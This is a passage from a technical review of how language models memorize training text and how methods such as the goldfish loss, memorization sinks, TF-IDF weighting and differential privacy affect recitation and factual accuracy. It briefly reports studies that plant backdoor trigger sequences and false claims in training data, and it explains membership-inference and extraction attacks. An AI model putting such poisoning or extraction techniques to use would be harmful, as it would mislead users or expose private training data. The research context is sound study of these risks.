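When trained on real text, the models memorized individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity, and then their predictions on new text began to improve. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left for separate examples has to store what the examples share. When there was enough training text and none of it was duplicated, the models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen.

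At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit for roughly every 500 tokens. Such a model can't memorize typical text, so the passages it recites must be exceptions, mostly text that recurs in the training data. The same arithmetic gives little reason to expect that suppressing recitation frees much room for other knowledge, since even at ten bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens would take up about 0.0035% of the capacity.

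### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

A model that has not stored a fact may still make a statement about it. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model gives as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate of hallucination from the number of facts that appear only once in the training data.

They start from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. If 20% of the documents in a large sample state a fact that appears in no other document in the sample, then about 20% of future documents will state a fact that the sample doesn't contain. If a model trained on the sample produces output that mirrors real text, about 20% of that output must therefore make factual claims that the sample doesn't contain. The model can't distinguish the true claims of this kind from the false ones, which vastly outnumber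 them, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

For n training documents, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300 · (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.7 percentage points. The third term can weaken the bound more. A person's birthday has 364 false alternatives, so for birthdays the term is 0.82 and the bound is useless. The general form of the theorem allows a lower level of confidence, and at 50% the term shrinks to less than 0.02. Kalai and Vempala's own example has more false alternatives, since it covers who ate what for lunch, when, where and why.

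The proof assumes that the documents are independent draws, that each contains at most one such fact, and that all of them are true. It also assumes that, given the training data, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another, which rules out clues such as Varga's Hungarian surname. The theorem doesn't cover facts that follow from rules, such as sums. It also gives no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of published articles, so false citations need another explanation.

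Calibration here concerns how often a model generates a statement, not how sure it is of an answer. Statements that a calibrated model generates with probability z have, on average, probability z in real text. A model that repeats only facts it has read twice avoids hallucination but is not calibrated. Kalai and Vempala point to GPT-4, whose calibration on a multiple-choice exam got worse when OpenAI trained it further, partly to reduce hallucination.

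The theorem doesn't cover token dropping, but we can use it to make a rough worst-case estimate. Suppose that dropping a fact's key token is as bad as deleting the fact from that document. Suppose also that 20% of the documents state a fact that appears once, 16% state a fact that appears twice in different words, and the rest state well-known facts. At k = 4, a quarter of the mentions disappear, and some facts with two mentions are left with one. About 24% of the remaining mentions are now the only mention of their fact, so the minimum hallucination rate rises by about four percentage points. At k = 50, it rises by 0.3 points. The true effect should be smaller, because models can learn dropped facts in other ways.

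### Why training favours calibration and tests favour guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why ordinary pretraining should produce calibrated models. Suppose we take every statement the model gives more than a certain probability and multiply those probabilities by a common factor. Any large network could easily learn this change, so if it would lower the loss, training has not finished. At the end of training, the model's total probability for these statements should therefore be about right.

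This argument requires a loss that represents the whole text. The goldfish loss chooses which tokens to drop regardless of their content, so the argument should still apply to it. Surprise masking leaves out the improbable spans, so a model trained with it could become overconfident about them without increasing its training loss. Both conclusions are inferences from the argument, not measurements.

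On this account, only base models, which have had no training beyond prediction, are bound to make errors. Kalai and colleagues reject the stronger view that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. The version they published in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, addresses why hallucination persists after further training. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with 10% confidence in its answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. With t = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

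One objection is that better scoring changes how a model uses its knowledge but adds no knowledge. Some of the answers the model withholds would have been right. Better scoring also works only as well as the model's confidence separates true claims from false ones, and the model needs stored information to separate them.

### How much information a fact needs

Guo and Li (2026) treated factual knowledge as a membership test, in which a model has to recognize the few true claims in a long list of plausible ones. They derived the minimum memory per fact needed for a given accuracy when true claims are rare. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked the reverse question of how many false claims a model with limited memory must accept.

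In their setting, chance alone decides which claims are true, and the training data contain every true one. The model gives each claim a score and accepts the claims above some threshold. Recall, a, is the share of true claims that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of false claims that it accepts. R is the information that the scores carry about which claims are true, divided by the number of true claims. Xu and colleagues measure it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). When there are many true claims but they form a vanishing share of the list,

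false-positive rate ≥ exp(−(R + h(a))/a), where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

At perfect recall, h(a) is zero and the bound is e^(−R), which follows from a counting argument. A model with perfect recall accepts a set of claims that includes all the true ones. A set containing 1% of the list narrows the search for each true claim by a factor of 100, which takes ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of information per fact. With 2 nats per fact, the model can narrow the search by at most a factor of e², so it accepts at least 13.5% of the false claims. For birthdays, that would be nearly 50 of the 364 wrong dates for each person.

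A model can lower its false-positive rate by accepting fewer claims. With 2 nats per fact, the lower bound on that rate falls to 4.4% at 80% recall and to 0.5% at 50% recall. Penalizing wrong answers is meant to produce this gain. But no threshold brings the false-positive rate to zero while recall stays above a fixed level. The theorem applies to claims that someone presents to the model, and a model that only names its best guess faces a different trade-off.

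These amounts are small compared with the capacity estimates. A false-positive rate of 1% needs 6.6 bits per fact, which is less than two parameters can hold at 3.6 bits each. Any shortage is therefore probably due more to what the model learns in training than to its size, and Xu and colleagues note that their bounds don't determine how training allocates capacity. If token dropping left a model with no information about Varga's birthplace, it would score the true claim like a false one. It would then fail to recognize Szeged if the threshold were high, and if the threshold were low enough to accept Szeged, it would accept other towns as readily. The same gap can thus appear as ignorance or as hallucination, depending on how developers have trained the model to answer.

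### Rules, atomic facts and excess memorization

Real knowledge also has structure. If Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, a rule about families gives Alice's grandmother, and a model that knows the rule needn't store her separately. Xu and colleagues extend their setting to a world in which rules and atomic facts together generate all the true claims, and the training data contain a random selection of these. They then split the information that a model holds about its training data into three parts:

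total = information about the rules + information about the atomic facts, given the rules + excess memorization

The last part records which true claims happened to be in the training data and adds no information about the world.

The split is exact, provided that the rules, the atomic facts and the selection are independent of one another. If a model can hold at most C nats in total, the three parts compete. For n₁ atomic facts and perfect recall of them, again with true claims rare,

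false-positive rate ≥ exp(−(C − C_rules − C_excess)/n₁)

C_rules is the least information the model needs to recover the rules. C_excess is the least excess memorization that would explain the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. Suppose a model can hold 6,000 nats and has 1,000 atomic facts to learn. If the rules take up 1,000 nats and excess memorization takes up 400, then 4.6 nats remain per fact and the false-positive rate is at least 1%. Without the excess memorization, 5 nats would remain per fact and the minimum rate would fall to 0.67%.

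Xu and colleagues looked for this competition in small transformers with up to 18 million parameters. They trained the models on an artificial network of facts, each linking two abstract entities, and raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 while keeping the number of training facts constant. With more rules, models of the same size generally accepted more false atomic claims, though larger models were less affected. These results support only the direction of the theory's prediction, because the experiment didn't measure the three kinds of information.

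This split suggests that discarding excess memorization should not reduce a model's knowledge of the world and might make room for more, whereas discarding atomic facts should reduce it, because no rule can restore them. But the learners in Brown and colleagues' result had to keep useless details because they couldn't tell them from useful ones. A training method that discards details without distinguishing between them will lose some of both.

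The training methods target exact wording, but none of these results separates a fact from its wording. Feldman's theory deals with labels, Kalai and Vempala's deals with facts however they are worded, and the claims in Xu and colleagues' model have no wording. The measure by Morris and colleagues includes wording, but it counts both "Szeged" and "repairing" as memorization if the reference model could predict neither. One could extend the three-way split by treating the choice of words as excess memorization, since Varga's biographer might have written "mending" instead of "repairing". But that would be wrong for a constitution or a poem, whose wording is itself a fact about the world.

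The theory thus predicts that removing atomic facts will do harm and that removing phrasing will do little, but it can't predict how much of each a given mask will remove.

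## Pretraining experiments with dropped tokens, from 1 to 70 billion parameters

Researchers have trained models with the goldfish loss at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. These models largely stopped reproducing verbatim the documents that appeared dozens of times in their training data, and their benchmark scores barely changed. It is much less clear whether they lost any facts, because the benchmarks mostly cover common knowledge and nobody seems to have tested the models on facts that appeared in only one wording.

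### The first experiments

Hans and colleagues began with a setup designed to produce as much memorization as possible. They trained Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained in the ordinary way, for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles of about 2,000 tokens each. The model reproduced 84 of the articles word for word when trained with the standard loss, and none when trained with the goldfish loss at k = 4. The goldfish-trained model still repeated fragments, and the word sequences its output shared with the originals (with gaps allowed) were about twice as long as those of a model that had not been trained on the articles.

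Their second experiment was closer to normal pretraining. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens, mostly web text. The rest, between 0.5% and 1%, was 2,000 Wikipedia passages of 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, each repeated 50 times at random points. A control model trained on web text alone. At k = 3 and k = 4, the goldfish models' ROUGE-L scores on the repeated passages mostly overlapped with the control's.

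Hans and colleagues also checked where each output first departed from the original text. With the hashed mask at k = 4, all 2,000 outputs departed from it, 81% of them at a token that the mask had dropped. At k = 128, 1,937 outputs departed, but only 41% of them at a dropped token. The rest departed at tokens that had counted in the loss 50 times, which suggests that a model of this size reproduces its training text imperfectly even without a mask.

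Hans and colleagues acknowledge that the goldfish models learned more slowly. After the same amount of input text, their loss on a sample of web text was higher than the standard model's. The losses were nearly identical once each model had trained on 20 billion supervised tokens, but at k = 4 the goldfish model needed a third more input text to reach that number. At k = 50, it would need only 2% more.

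The standard, goldfish and control models showed no systematic difference on a set of common benchmarks, except on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. The control did poorly on BoolQ, and adding the Wikipedia passages to the training data raised the score as much with the goldfish loss as with the standard loss. The goldfish models had therefore gained something from documents they couldn't recite. But because BoolQ supplies the passage, the gain may come more from practice in reading Wikipedia's prose than from recall of facts. About 62% of the answers are "yes", so a small model can also raise its score just by answering "yes" more often.

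### Whether the models kept the content

The result most relevant to knowledge is in an appendix, where Hans and colleagues measured how close in meaning the models' outputs were to the original articles. They used BERTScore, which uses an older language model, BERT, to represent each token in its context as a list of numbers. The score pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities, so "mending organs" scores high against "repairing organs".

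The goldfish model scored 75%, the standard model 97% and the control 5%. The standard model reproduced about 85% of passages exactly and the goldfish model reproduced none, so these figures probably come from the experiment with 100 articles. Hans and colleagues conclude that the goldfish model retains the knowledge in its training text without memorizing the text.

The 70-point lead over the control shows that the model learned a great deal about these articles, but much of what it learned could be wording. The mask left three quarters of the tokens in the loss, and the model trained on each of them 100 times. The model could repeat most of those tokens, put a wrong name or year wherever the mask had dropped one, and still score well, as it could on ROUGE-L.

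Continuing an article also differs from answering a question about it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compares two models that had learned the same new facts about capitals. They completed the facts with 99.5% and 99.7% accuracy when given the wording used in training. Their accuracy on other forms of request differed sharply, depending on whether they had practised those forms before learning the facts. Without that practice, a model could still fail almost every time it had to put the same fact in a list. A goldfish model that continues an article sensibly may therefore be unable to answer questions about it.

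Hans and colleagues didn't ask their models such questions. Even if they had, results from training on an article 100 times would be a poor guide to what a model learns about a person whose biography appears once or twice in its training data.

### Detecting the training documents

In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether the model trained on a given document. Hans and colleagues tried two such tests on the 1.1-billion-parameter models, using the 2,000 repeated Wikipedia passages and 2,000 others that the models had not seen. The simpler test flags passages with a low loss. It can also flag repetitive text that the model never saw, because such text is easy to predict. The stronger test corrects for this by dividing the loss by the passage's size after compression with zlib, a standard compression program.

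The table shows the share of training passages that each test detected when it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the unseen ones:

| | Loss alone | Loss relative to compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Goldfish, k = 3 | 3.45% | 69.50% |
| Goldfish, k = 4 | 8.45% | 88.50% |
| Goldfish, k = 8 | 54.55% | 95.75% |
| Goldfish, k = 32 | 92.20% | 99.35% |
| Standard loss | 97.60% | 99.75% |

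At k = 4, the mask prevented recitation, but nearly nine in ten passages were still detectable, so the goldfish loss clearly doesn't eliminate excess memorization. The test can't measure how much remains, because a little information about each passage is enough to detect it.

The test also doesn't show what happened to the facts, because it averages the loss over the whole passage, and most of the passage's tokens counted toward the training loss. An average over only the dropped tokens would show whether the model had learned them in some other way, but Hans and colleagues don't report one.

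They also tried to extract the passages with a beam search that kept 30 candidate continuations at each step. The model with k = 3 still resisted extraction. At larger values of k, which drop fewer tokens, beam search had a larger advantage over greedy decoding, so these masks give less protection against a determined attacker.

### Books and larger models

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of the text came from Project Gutenberg books, in passages of 8,192 tokens, and the rest was educational web text. They sorted some of the book passages into groups of 500 and included each group in the training data a fixed number of times, from 1 to 128.

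Given a 50-token prompt, the standard 8B model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of the 500 passages it had seen most often, 128 times each. On 500-token continuations, its ROUGE-L score was above 0.95 for most of the 500. The goldfish version, with k = 50 and a context width of 50, scored below 0.4. Two unrelated passages score about 0.18, so the mask greatly reduced recall but didn't eliminate it. The goldfish scores still rose slightly with model size and repetition.

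The study's main finding was that recitation depends on where a passage sits in the training sequence. Models recited best when the prompt came from the beginning of a sequence, and recall fell sharply if the prompt started even a hundred tokens later. Xu and colleagues used this finding to suppress recitation in a second way. They filled the first 4,000 tokens of each sequence with unrelated book text, so that the protected passage began in the middle, and kept every token in the loss.

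With this arrangement, the 8B model's average ROUGE-L score on passages it had seen 128 times was 0.181, compared with 0.965 for the ordinary arrangement. Yet the model had learned a lot about the passages, since its perplexity on the true continuation was 3.6, compared with 82 for passages it had seen once. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, given the true text up to that point. A model can therefore score no better than chance on a recitation test and still predict the same text far better than it would have without the training. Low perplexity also doesn't show whether a model learned facts or phrasing, but it makes the low recitation scores of goldfish models weaker evidence that they failed to learn something.

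Xu and colleagues also compared their standard and goldfish models on common benchmarks. The first row of the table gives perplexity (lower is better) on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| | Guessing | 1B standard | 1B goldfish | 3B standard | 3B goldfish | 8B standard | 8B goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | – | 18.71 | 18.96 | 15.42 | 15.01 | 13.15 | 12.44 |
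| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 25 | 40.43 | 40.44 | 46.13 | 46.01 | 49.74 | 50.29 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 68.10 | 67.68 | 73.65 | 71.84 | 75.97 | 76.89 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 25 | 33.36 | 32.08 | 38.40 | 36.52 | 42.24 | 43.00 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 71.00 | 71.11 | 73.99 | 73.72 | 75.52 | 75.63 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 50 | 53.91 | 53.43 | 57.06 | 58.41 | 61.88 | 62.43 |
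| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 21.79 | 19.00 | 21.87 | 20.72 | 20.56 | 20.39 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25 | 23.65 | 25.10 | 25.69 | 25.42 | 24.53 | 26.98 |

They conclude that suppressing memorization in pretraining can address copyright concerns and even improve a model's capabilities. The table supports the more modest claim that dropping 2% of tokens did no visible damage to general skills.

### What the benchmarks can detect

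All six models scored close to chance on MMLU, the benchmark that comes closest to testing factual knowledge, with questions on subjects from law to medicine. The 8B goldfish model beat the standard one by 2.5 points, but a preference for one letter can produce a difference of this size. The correct option is D somewhat more often than A, so a model that always picks the same letter scores between 23% and 27%, depending on the letter. The CommonsenseQA scores are also at chance level, so neither test could have revealed a loss of knowledge.

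On the benchmarks where the models did better than chance, the differences are small and go in both directions. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and Xu and colleagues trained one model of each kind. The goldfish loss made WikiText perplexity slightly worse at 1B and better at 3B and 8B, where the standard models memorized more. We would expect this if memorizing book passages used up capacity that the model could have spent on general prediction, but it could also be luck. Ordinary training choices have larger effects. In the same study, quadrupling the batch size raised the 1B model's perplexity from 18.7 to 22.9.

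A more basic problem is that these benchmarks would show equal scores whether or not the mask destroys rare facts, and better models would not change this. Suppose a model answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and every correct answer is a single token that appears in only one wording. At k = 50, the mask would lower the score by 1.2 points on average, even if the model had no other way to learn the answers. That is less than the standard error on ARC-Challenge. The actual expected loss is close to zero, because benchmark questions mostly concern facts that appear in many wordings.

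A mask with k = 4 puts at risk a quarter of the answers that appear in only one wording, and a suitable test would easily detect an effect that large. But Hans and colleagues used that mask to pretrain models with 1.1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, and such models can recall few rare facts anyway. The more capable models in these experiments were all trained with the weaker mask.

### Apertus at 8 and 70 billion parameters

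The largest of these models belong to the Apertus family, described in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025). The team trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using the same mask as Xu and colleagues. The training data included Gutenberg passages repeated up to 128 times.

Average ROUGE-L scores on these passages stayed at about 0.18, the level for unrelated text, regardless of how often the passages appeared in training or how long the prompt was (up to 5,000 tokens). With 500-token prompts, the 70B model scored 0.178 on passages that never appeared in its training and 0.188 on those that appeared 128 times.

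Low ROUGE-L scores can also result from poor writing. Under greedy decoding, the models often fell into loops, and repetitive text overlaps little with a novel. Distinct tokens made up 22% to 31% of the 70B model's greedy output, compared with 54% of the original passages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore repeated the test with sampling, which raised the figure to 50% but left the ROUGE-L scores at the same level. Repeated exposure still had some effect on the greedy outputs, which were more varied for passages the model had seen 128 times than for unseen ones.

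The averages don't show that the models reproduced a few famous works, because web copies exposed the dropped tokens, or that they scored high on tables, recipe lists and contents pages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute these high scores to the model having learned a template. This is plausible, because a model can easily match a page of repeated headings and units that it hasn't seen. But lists and tables can also contain many facts, and a high score alone doesn't show whether the model got the quantities right. A comparison with unseen recipes and tables would help distinguish template learning from memorization.

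It is hard to tell how much of the suppression is due to the goldfish loss. There seems to be no Apertus model of either size trained with the standard loss, which is understandable, as the 70B run took about 6 million GPU hours. The repeated passages were also diluted in trillions of tokens of other text, compared with 83 billion in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. Hernández-Cano and colleagues did train a 3B model that reached a lower loss than a conventional baseline, but it combined the goldfish loss with a new optimizer, a new activation function and other changes. For evidence that the goldfish loss alone preserves performance, they rely on the benchmark table by Xu and colleagues.

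### How Apertus chooses its dropped tokens

The published descriptions of Apertus disagree about the mask. Both the technical report and *Apertus*, the conference paper from July 2026, state that training samples the mask at random for each batch. Such a mask would do almost nothing to prevent memorization of passages that recur.

The algorithm in the technical report's appendix shows that the mask is hashed. While preparing the training data, a program multiplies the token IDs in each 50-token window and uses the product to look up a number in a fixed table of random numbers. That number determines whether the program drops a token.

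Other parts of the technical report fit this reading. Hernández-Cano and colleagues attribute the recitation of famous works to "deterministic hashing", and they planted random strings behind varying prefixes to get around the hash. The statement about random sampling is probably loose wording.

The algorithm also never drops the first 49 tokens of a training sequence, because a full window needs 50, so a short text at the start of a sequence gets no protection. It replaces dropped tokens with a placeholder but doesn't specify whether the model still reads the originals, though the formula for the loss implies that the model does. If the model didn't read them, it would have fewer ways to learn a dropped fact.

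### Whether the loss explains factual errors in Apertus

Apertus is weaker on knowledge than some models of similar size, but the gap alone doesn't show that the goldfish loss is the cause. In *Apertus*, the 70B chat model averaged 61.8 across four knowledge benchmarks, compared with 71.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 73.1 for Qwen 2.5 72B. The 8B chat model averaged 56.4, the best result among fully open models of its size but below the 58.8 of Llama 3.1 8B.

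These models differ in many ways besides the loss. The Apertus developers removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the multilingual data to respect website owners' wishes, and about 40% of the training data was in languages other than English. They also suspect they set the 70B model's learning rate too low.

Further training on instructions and answers can matter even more. In one experiment, the developers fine-tuned the same partly trained 8B model on different collections of examples. When they left out the examples with unsuitable licences, the MMLU score fell from 53.8% to 39.1%, a larger difference than the gap between Apertus 70B and Qwen. The goldfish loss did not cause the drop. Since every version started from the same weights, most of it probably reflects how the models had learned to respond to questions, not how many facts they had stored during pretraining.

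The mask is also unlikely to be the main cause because it hardly affects the common facts that make up most of these benchmarks. It could still cause a wrong answer about an obscure person. The developers released their data preparation scripts, so one could in principle check whether the mask dropped the answer in every training document that mentioned it.

The Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus 1.5 on July 24, 2026. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), it builds on the 1.0 models. It is unclear whether the developers kept the goldfish loss for the additional training. If they switched to the standard loss, the new models could have learned some of the tokens the mask had previously dropped, and could recite more. The results for Apertus 1.0 therefore can't be assumed to hold for 1.5.

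### Rare facts and calibration

No published test appears to measure how well goldfish models recall rare facts or how well calibrated they are. The similar losses on web text that Hans and colleagues found don't show whether the models are well calibrated, because the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy function words and word endings. A model could become overconfident about names and dates and slightly better at everything else without changing the average.

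A test of rare facts would have to distinguish facts that a model never stored from those it can't retrieve. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. The models it tested had stored the rare facts almost as often as the popular ones but were worse at retrieving them. If a goldfish model couldn't name Varga's birthplace, the mask might have kept the model from storing the town, or the model might have stored it but failed to retrieve it, as ordinary models often do. Comparing dropped answers with equally rare supervised ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

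Apertus was already trained on some of the material needed for such a test. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) created web-style documents about invented events, along with questions about them, to study memorization of facts separately from memorization of text. The Apertus developers added a modified version of this dataset to their pretraining data, with 100 events and 15 documents per event. They held back one group of documents and repeated three others 10, 100 and 1,000 times. They also planted false claims about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each claim, to see whether the models would learn them and retain them through later training.

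Results from either dataset don't seem to be available yet. Good scores on the invented events could show that goldfish models learn facts from varied text that they can't recite. But the scores would reveal little about facts with a single wording, because several documents describe each event and the mask will rarely drop the same answer from all of them. To test those facts, researchers would need to pick out the details that only one document mentions.

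## Experiments that penalize, reweight or isolate exact recall

Dropping a token from the loss only withholds training on it. Other methods penalize a model for reciting its training text, change how much each token counts in training, confine recitation to neurons that developers can delete, or limit how much any single passage can influence the model. The best evidence about factual accuracy comes from differential privacy, which is the last of these methods. Models trained with it make more false claims than comparable models trained without it. For the other methods, researchers have mostly measured loss and general skills.

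### Training against a token

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities, with a higher logit giving a higher probability. Each step of ordinary training raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability.

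Gradient ascent reverses this on chosen passages, so that training raises the loss instead of lowering it. Unlikelihood training, which researchers first used to stop models from repeating themselves, replaces −log p with −log(1 − p) for each unwanted token. The table shows how far one step would move the logit of "Szeged" in Ilse Varga's biography, in units of the learning rate, if the step acted on the logit directly:

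| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | +0.10 | +0.98 |
| Token dropping | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | −0.10 | −0.98 |
| Unlikelihood training | −0.90 | −0.02 |

Gradient ascent pushes a token's probability down harder as the token becomes less likely. Its loss has no upper limit, so developers have to stop early or mix in ordinary training on other text. Unlikelihood training pushes less as the token becomes improbable. Both methods shift the lost probability to other tokens, mainly those that were already likely, so if Budapest was the second most likely answer, the model learns to answer Budapest.

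A penalty can therefore make a model assign a fact less probability than if it had never seen it. A model that never trained on Varga's biography would give Szeged some probability because of her Hungarian surname. A penalized model may give it less, and an attacker who noticed the gap could work out which town the text had named. Token dropping doesn't push the probability below what the rest of training supports.

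These consequences follow from the formulas, but experiments are needed to show how far they spread beyond the penalized wording. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to remove memorized passages by raising the model's loss on them, some of which also trained on text the model was meant to retain. It reports that all such methods tend to damage general ability, but this finding doesn't show how much of the damage is to factual knowledge or calibration.

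### Regularizers on very small models

A regularizer is an addition to training that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them. Spectral norm regularization penalizes weights that greatly amplify small changes in the input. Loss truncation drops the highest-loss examples from each batch. Example-tied dropout gives each training example its own small set of weights, which developers delete after training.

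The comparison used four-layer models, some trained on number sequences that follow a rule and some on Wikipedia. Sakarvadia and colleagues corrupted a small part of the data in two ways. In "noise" sequences they changed random numbers by one. In "backdoor" sequences a trigger was followed by a single token, repeated to the end. They then counted how many corrupted continuations the model reproduced exactly, and tested its accuracy on clean sequences. For the number models, the results were:

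| | Noise memorized | Accuracy | Backdoors memorized | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added regularizer | 34.7% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Spectral norm | 0.05% | 96.8% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Loss truncation | 12.0% | 95.3% | 99.2% | 96.5% |
| Example-tied dropout | 0.0% | 41.6% | 0.2% | 36.4% |

Spectral norm regularization almost eliminated memorized noise without visibly reducing accuracy, but accuracy here only measures whether the model has learned the rule. Atomic facts are as arbitrary as the noise, so a regularizer that removes the noise might well remove them too, and this test would not detect the loss.

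The method did not carry over to text. In the Wikipedia models, memorized noise rose from 13.1% to 16.5% with spectral norm regularization and fell only to 12.9% with loss truncation, while perplexity barely changed. The backdoor results for text are hard to interpret because the published table shows both methods cutting memorization from 100% to about 15%, yet the paper concludes that neither substantially prevented it. The spectral norm figures for backdoors are also nearly identical to those for noise, which suggests a copying error.

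Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that regularizers are slow, unreliable and unlikely to work in large models. They tested regularizers only on their small models, and they did not test the goldfish loss. They prefer to remove weights from trained models.

### Neurons set aside for recitation

Ghosal and colleagues developed a more successful method related to example-tied dropout. They wanted to stop a model from reciting repeated text but keep the general lessons it learned from that text. They first tried training one group of neurons only on repeated passages and the remaining neurons on everything else. The model did worse on new text, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the first group made it worse still, because the other neurons had come to depend on it.

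The final method, memorization sinks, keeps 70% of the neurons in the model's feedforward layers active for every passage. The other 30% form a pool. Each passage has an ID that determines which neurons in the pool are active, so the same ones are active whenever the passage recurs. After training, developers delete the whole pool.

Every passage reinforces general patterns, so the shared neurons learn them. Only the passage itself reinforces its exact wording, and in an ordinary model, training on other text partly erases that wording between repetitions. Pool neurons are active less often, so they lose less of it. Once the pool neurons help the model predict a passage well, 1 − p is small, and the shared neurons learn little from further repetitions.

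In a small test, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 simple children's stories, plus another 100 stories repeated 128 times each. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories fell almost to zero. With the pool deleted, the loss on those stories was about two thirds of what a model that had not memorized them would have. The loss on new stories was about the same as with ordinary training, and lower than when the repeated stories were left out of training. Results were similar for models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained mostly on web text, where deleting the pool closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones.

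The model thus kept the general benefit of repeated text, but also some of the wording. Ghosal and colleagues leave resistance to determined extraction for future work. The method also needs to recognize repetitions. It still worked when 10% of them had wrong IDs but worked much less well at 50%, so reworded copies could be a problem, as they are for the goldfish loss.

The main experiments measured loss, not factual recall or calibration. If the explanation above is right, a model should store a fact that appears only in one repeated passage the same way it stores the passage's wording, so deleting the pool should remove much of both. A fact that appears in several differently worded passages should end up in the shared neurons. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

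### Weighting tokens by how distinctive they are

A gentler option is to keep every token in the loss but count some more than others. Search engines have long ranked words by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one document and rare in the rest. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, use the score as a weight:

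L = −(1/T) · Σ wₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with wₜ proportional to tf · (ln((1 + N)/(1 + df)) + 1)

Here tf is the number of times the token occurs in its passage, N is the number of passages in a buffer of recent batches, and df is the number of those passages that contain the token. The program scales the weights to average 1.

This formula doesn't reliably shift training from function words to informative ones, although Li and colleagues say it does. With the batch size in their memorization tests, N is 128, so a token found in every passage gets a factor of 1 and a token found in only one gets 5.17. The program multiplies this factor by tf, so if "Szeged" occurs once in a passage and "the" occurs six times, each "the" has the higher weight. Six is a modest count for "the" in 256 tokens of English prose. The weighting favours tokens that a passage repeats, so a birthplace mentioned once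 may count for less than it would in ordinary training.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained models, with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 passages of mixed text plus 100 Wikipedia passages repeated ten times each. They then prompted each model with the start of a repeated passage and measured the longest run of tokens that its output shared with the original. Most fine-tuning runs used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices.

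With LoRA, the weighting shortened the longest shared run by 14% on average. But the runs were already only about two to four tokens long, which any two English texts may share. Full fine-tuning of the smallest model is more informative. The average run fell by 58%, from 8.30 tokens to 3.50, and the longest fell from 128 to 18.

In one published example, from an article about the arsenal in Little Rock, the ordinary model correctly recited that a company of sixty-five men arrived there in November 1860. The weighted model wrote that the arsenal closed in 1917, although the army had given up the site in the early 1890s. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a low recitation score can accompany a false statement.

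Perplexity on other Wikipedia text improved in five of six configurations, falling from 20.94 to 16.06 in full fine-tuning, and got slightly worse in the sixth, Pythia 1.4B. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset that, like BoolQ, supplies a passage containing the answer. The share of exactly correct answers fell in all six configurations, by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. They treat these differences as noise, but a decline in every configuration suggests a small but real effect. They didn't test calibration or recall from the weights.

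### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from any one training example, whether wording or fact. The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example, which is the direction that example would move the weights. It shrinks, or clips, any gradient longer than a fixed limit, then sums the gradients and adds random noise. The model can still learn patterns that many examples share, but the noise mostly hides details from a single example.

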